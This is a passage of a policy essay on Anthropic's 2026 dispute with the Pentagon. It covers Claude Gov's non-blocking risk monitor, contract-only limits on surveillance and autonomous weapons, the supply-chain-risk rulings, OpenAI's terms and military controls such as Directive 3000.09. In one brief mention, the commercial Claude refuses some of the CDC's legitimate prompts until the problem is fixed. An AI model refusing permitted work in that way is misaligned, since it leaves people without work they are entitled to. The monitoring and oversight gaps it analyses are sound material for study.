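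The European Commission's 2025 guidelines limit the workplace exception for "safety" to protecting life and health, so a shop can't scan its staff for signs of nervousness to prevent theft. Detecting tiredness in a pilot or driver doesn't need the exception, because the Act doesn't count tiredness as an emotion.

### The limits Anthropic kept

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used versions called Claude Gov. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score. The monitor couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

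Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was also looser, allowing offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. By contrast, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial Claude in 2025, the model refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. A security purpose had therefore weakened model-level safeguards before any dispute began. Some institutional safeguards were stricter, since the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work. But that vetting mainly concerns whether a company can protect secrets, not how the military uses its product.

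Anthropic kept two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. They existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, he wrote that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, on a massive scale. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without a person, mainly because current AI is too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital for defence and offered to help make them more reliable.

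### The Pentagon's case for "any lawful use"

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI services contract. Officials argued that the law and military commanders should set the limits, and that no supplier should have a veto. A Pentagon spokesman said the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported.

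The two sides therefore seemed to agree on much of what the military should not do, but disagreed about who should prevent it. If Amodei is right that buying personal records in bulk is legal, an "any lawful use" term would permit what many people would call mass surveillance. The Pentagon could answer that Congress should close that gap, since voters can remove members of Congress but not Anthropic's executives.

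Officials also said they couldn't rely on Claude in a war. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had suggested that the military call it in real time to request an exception to a limit. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael feared that Anthropic might disable its software. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, citing the uncertainty when a crucial supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

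Anthropic replied that its limits covered broad types of use and gave it no role in operational decisions. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger, while the second implied Claude was essential.

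Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. These orders resemble the exceptional measures described in securitization theory, but officials directed them at a supplier that had insisted on two safeguards.

### Two courts and two laws

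Hegseth's formal designation relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Military procurement law from 2010 | Federal procurement law from 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why officials acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
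| Result | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. The government no longer disputed that Anthropic could not access Claude once the military had installed it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Michael told Amodei "I think we are very close here" in an email about a new contract the day after Hegseth signed the designation.

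That email is strong evidence that Michael did not see Anthropic as a likely saboteur. It is also consistent with a sincere wish for a contract without the two limits, which is closer to how the appeals court understood the case.

The appeals court's majority held that a company can be a supply-chain risk without bad intentions. It said the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, the majority did not treat the lack of a remote off switch as decisive. Lin had given more weight to the Pentagon's testing of each new version before use. Testing is a good way to catch obvious changes in a model, but it may miss behaviour that appears only in unusual situations. That weakness applies to every developer's models, so it doesn't explain why only Anthropic should get the label.

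Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law covered deliberate and deceptive subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, also says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could be used to coerce suppliers.

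The rulings disagree less than their results suggest, because the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law. They do disagree about whether officials acted because of Anthropic's speech. Neither court required the Pentagon to buy Claude.

The label under the 2018 law remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. He noted that the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

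### The terms other developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised the company's concerns. xAI had reportedly agreed to all lawful uses in classified work, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the February 27 orders.

According to OpenAI's published account, its contract also allowed use for all lawful purposes, but barred the system from directing autonomous weapons by itself where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI later added wording against intentionally using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It said it would run its models on cloud servers with its own safeguards and keep security-cleared staff involved.

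Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would have applied whatever Pentagon policy required, whereas OpenAI's depends partly on a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. But OpenAI said it kept technical safeguards, while Anthropic relied on a contract it couldn't enforce technically. Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in an internal message that leaked, and later apologised for the message. Outsiders can't test the classified version, so they can't tell whether he was right about the safeguards.

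Under each contract, the Pentagon either got a model with fewer restrictions than the public version or tried to remove the remaining ones. One explanation is the Pentagon's security purpose. Another is that it is a large customer with trained staff and considerable bargaining power. In July 2025, it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

### Whether military controls fill the gap

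A defender of the Pentagon could say that it replaces a supplier's limits with its own. The best known of the Pentagon's limits are in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most fully autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

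These requirements are substantial but looser than Anthropic's limit. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. It exempts some defensive weapons from senior review, and the deputy defense secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. It also doesn't address surveillance.

Lawyers review new weapons to decide whether soldiers could use them lawfully. A model that summarises intelligence or suggests a plan may not count as a weapon, so it could influence an attack without such a review. Command responsibility covers more situations. A commander can be punished for failing to prevent crimes by subordinates that the commander knew or should have known about. But if a model misidentifies a bus as a military truck and an officer reasonably relies on the result, there may be no crime to punish.

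| Control | What outsiders can check | What they usually can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The published rules | Which weapons officials reviewed, exempted or approved |
| Legal reviews of weapons | The duty to hold them | Most of the reviews and their reasoning |
| Classified testing | Details that emerge in court or official reports | The full tests, failure rates and fixes |
| Command responsibility | The law and public trials | Incidents that nobody reports or investigates |
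| Supplier's contract limits | Terms that either side publishes | Whether military users follow them |

Anthropic said in the lawsuit that cloud providers and the Pentagon do classified testing of each new Claude model before the military uses it, comparing its answers with answers from earlier models and from people. The government did not dispute this. The public record doesn't show how well Claude performed or what score would have kept it out of use.

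Military systems may therefore have strong controls that a survey of public documents would miss, just as the AI Agent Index could miss an undocumented sandbox. Secrecy could also hide weak controls. Comparing published safeguards can show that suppliers place fewer limits on security customers, but not that those customers have fewer controls overall.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's two limits ever changed what the military did. Amodei said that, to the company's knowledge, the limits had not slowed the adoption of Claude. But Anthropic couldn't see the prompts, so it might not have known if someone had dropped a plan because of the limits or had ignored them.
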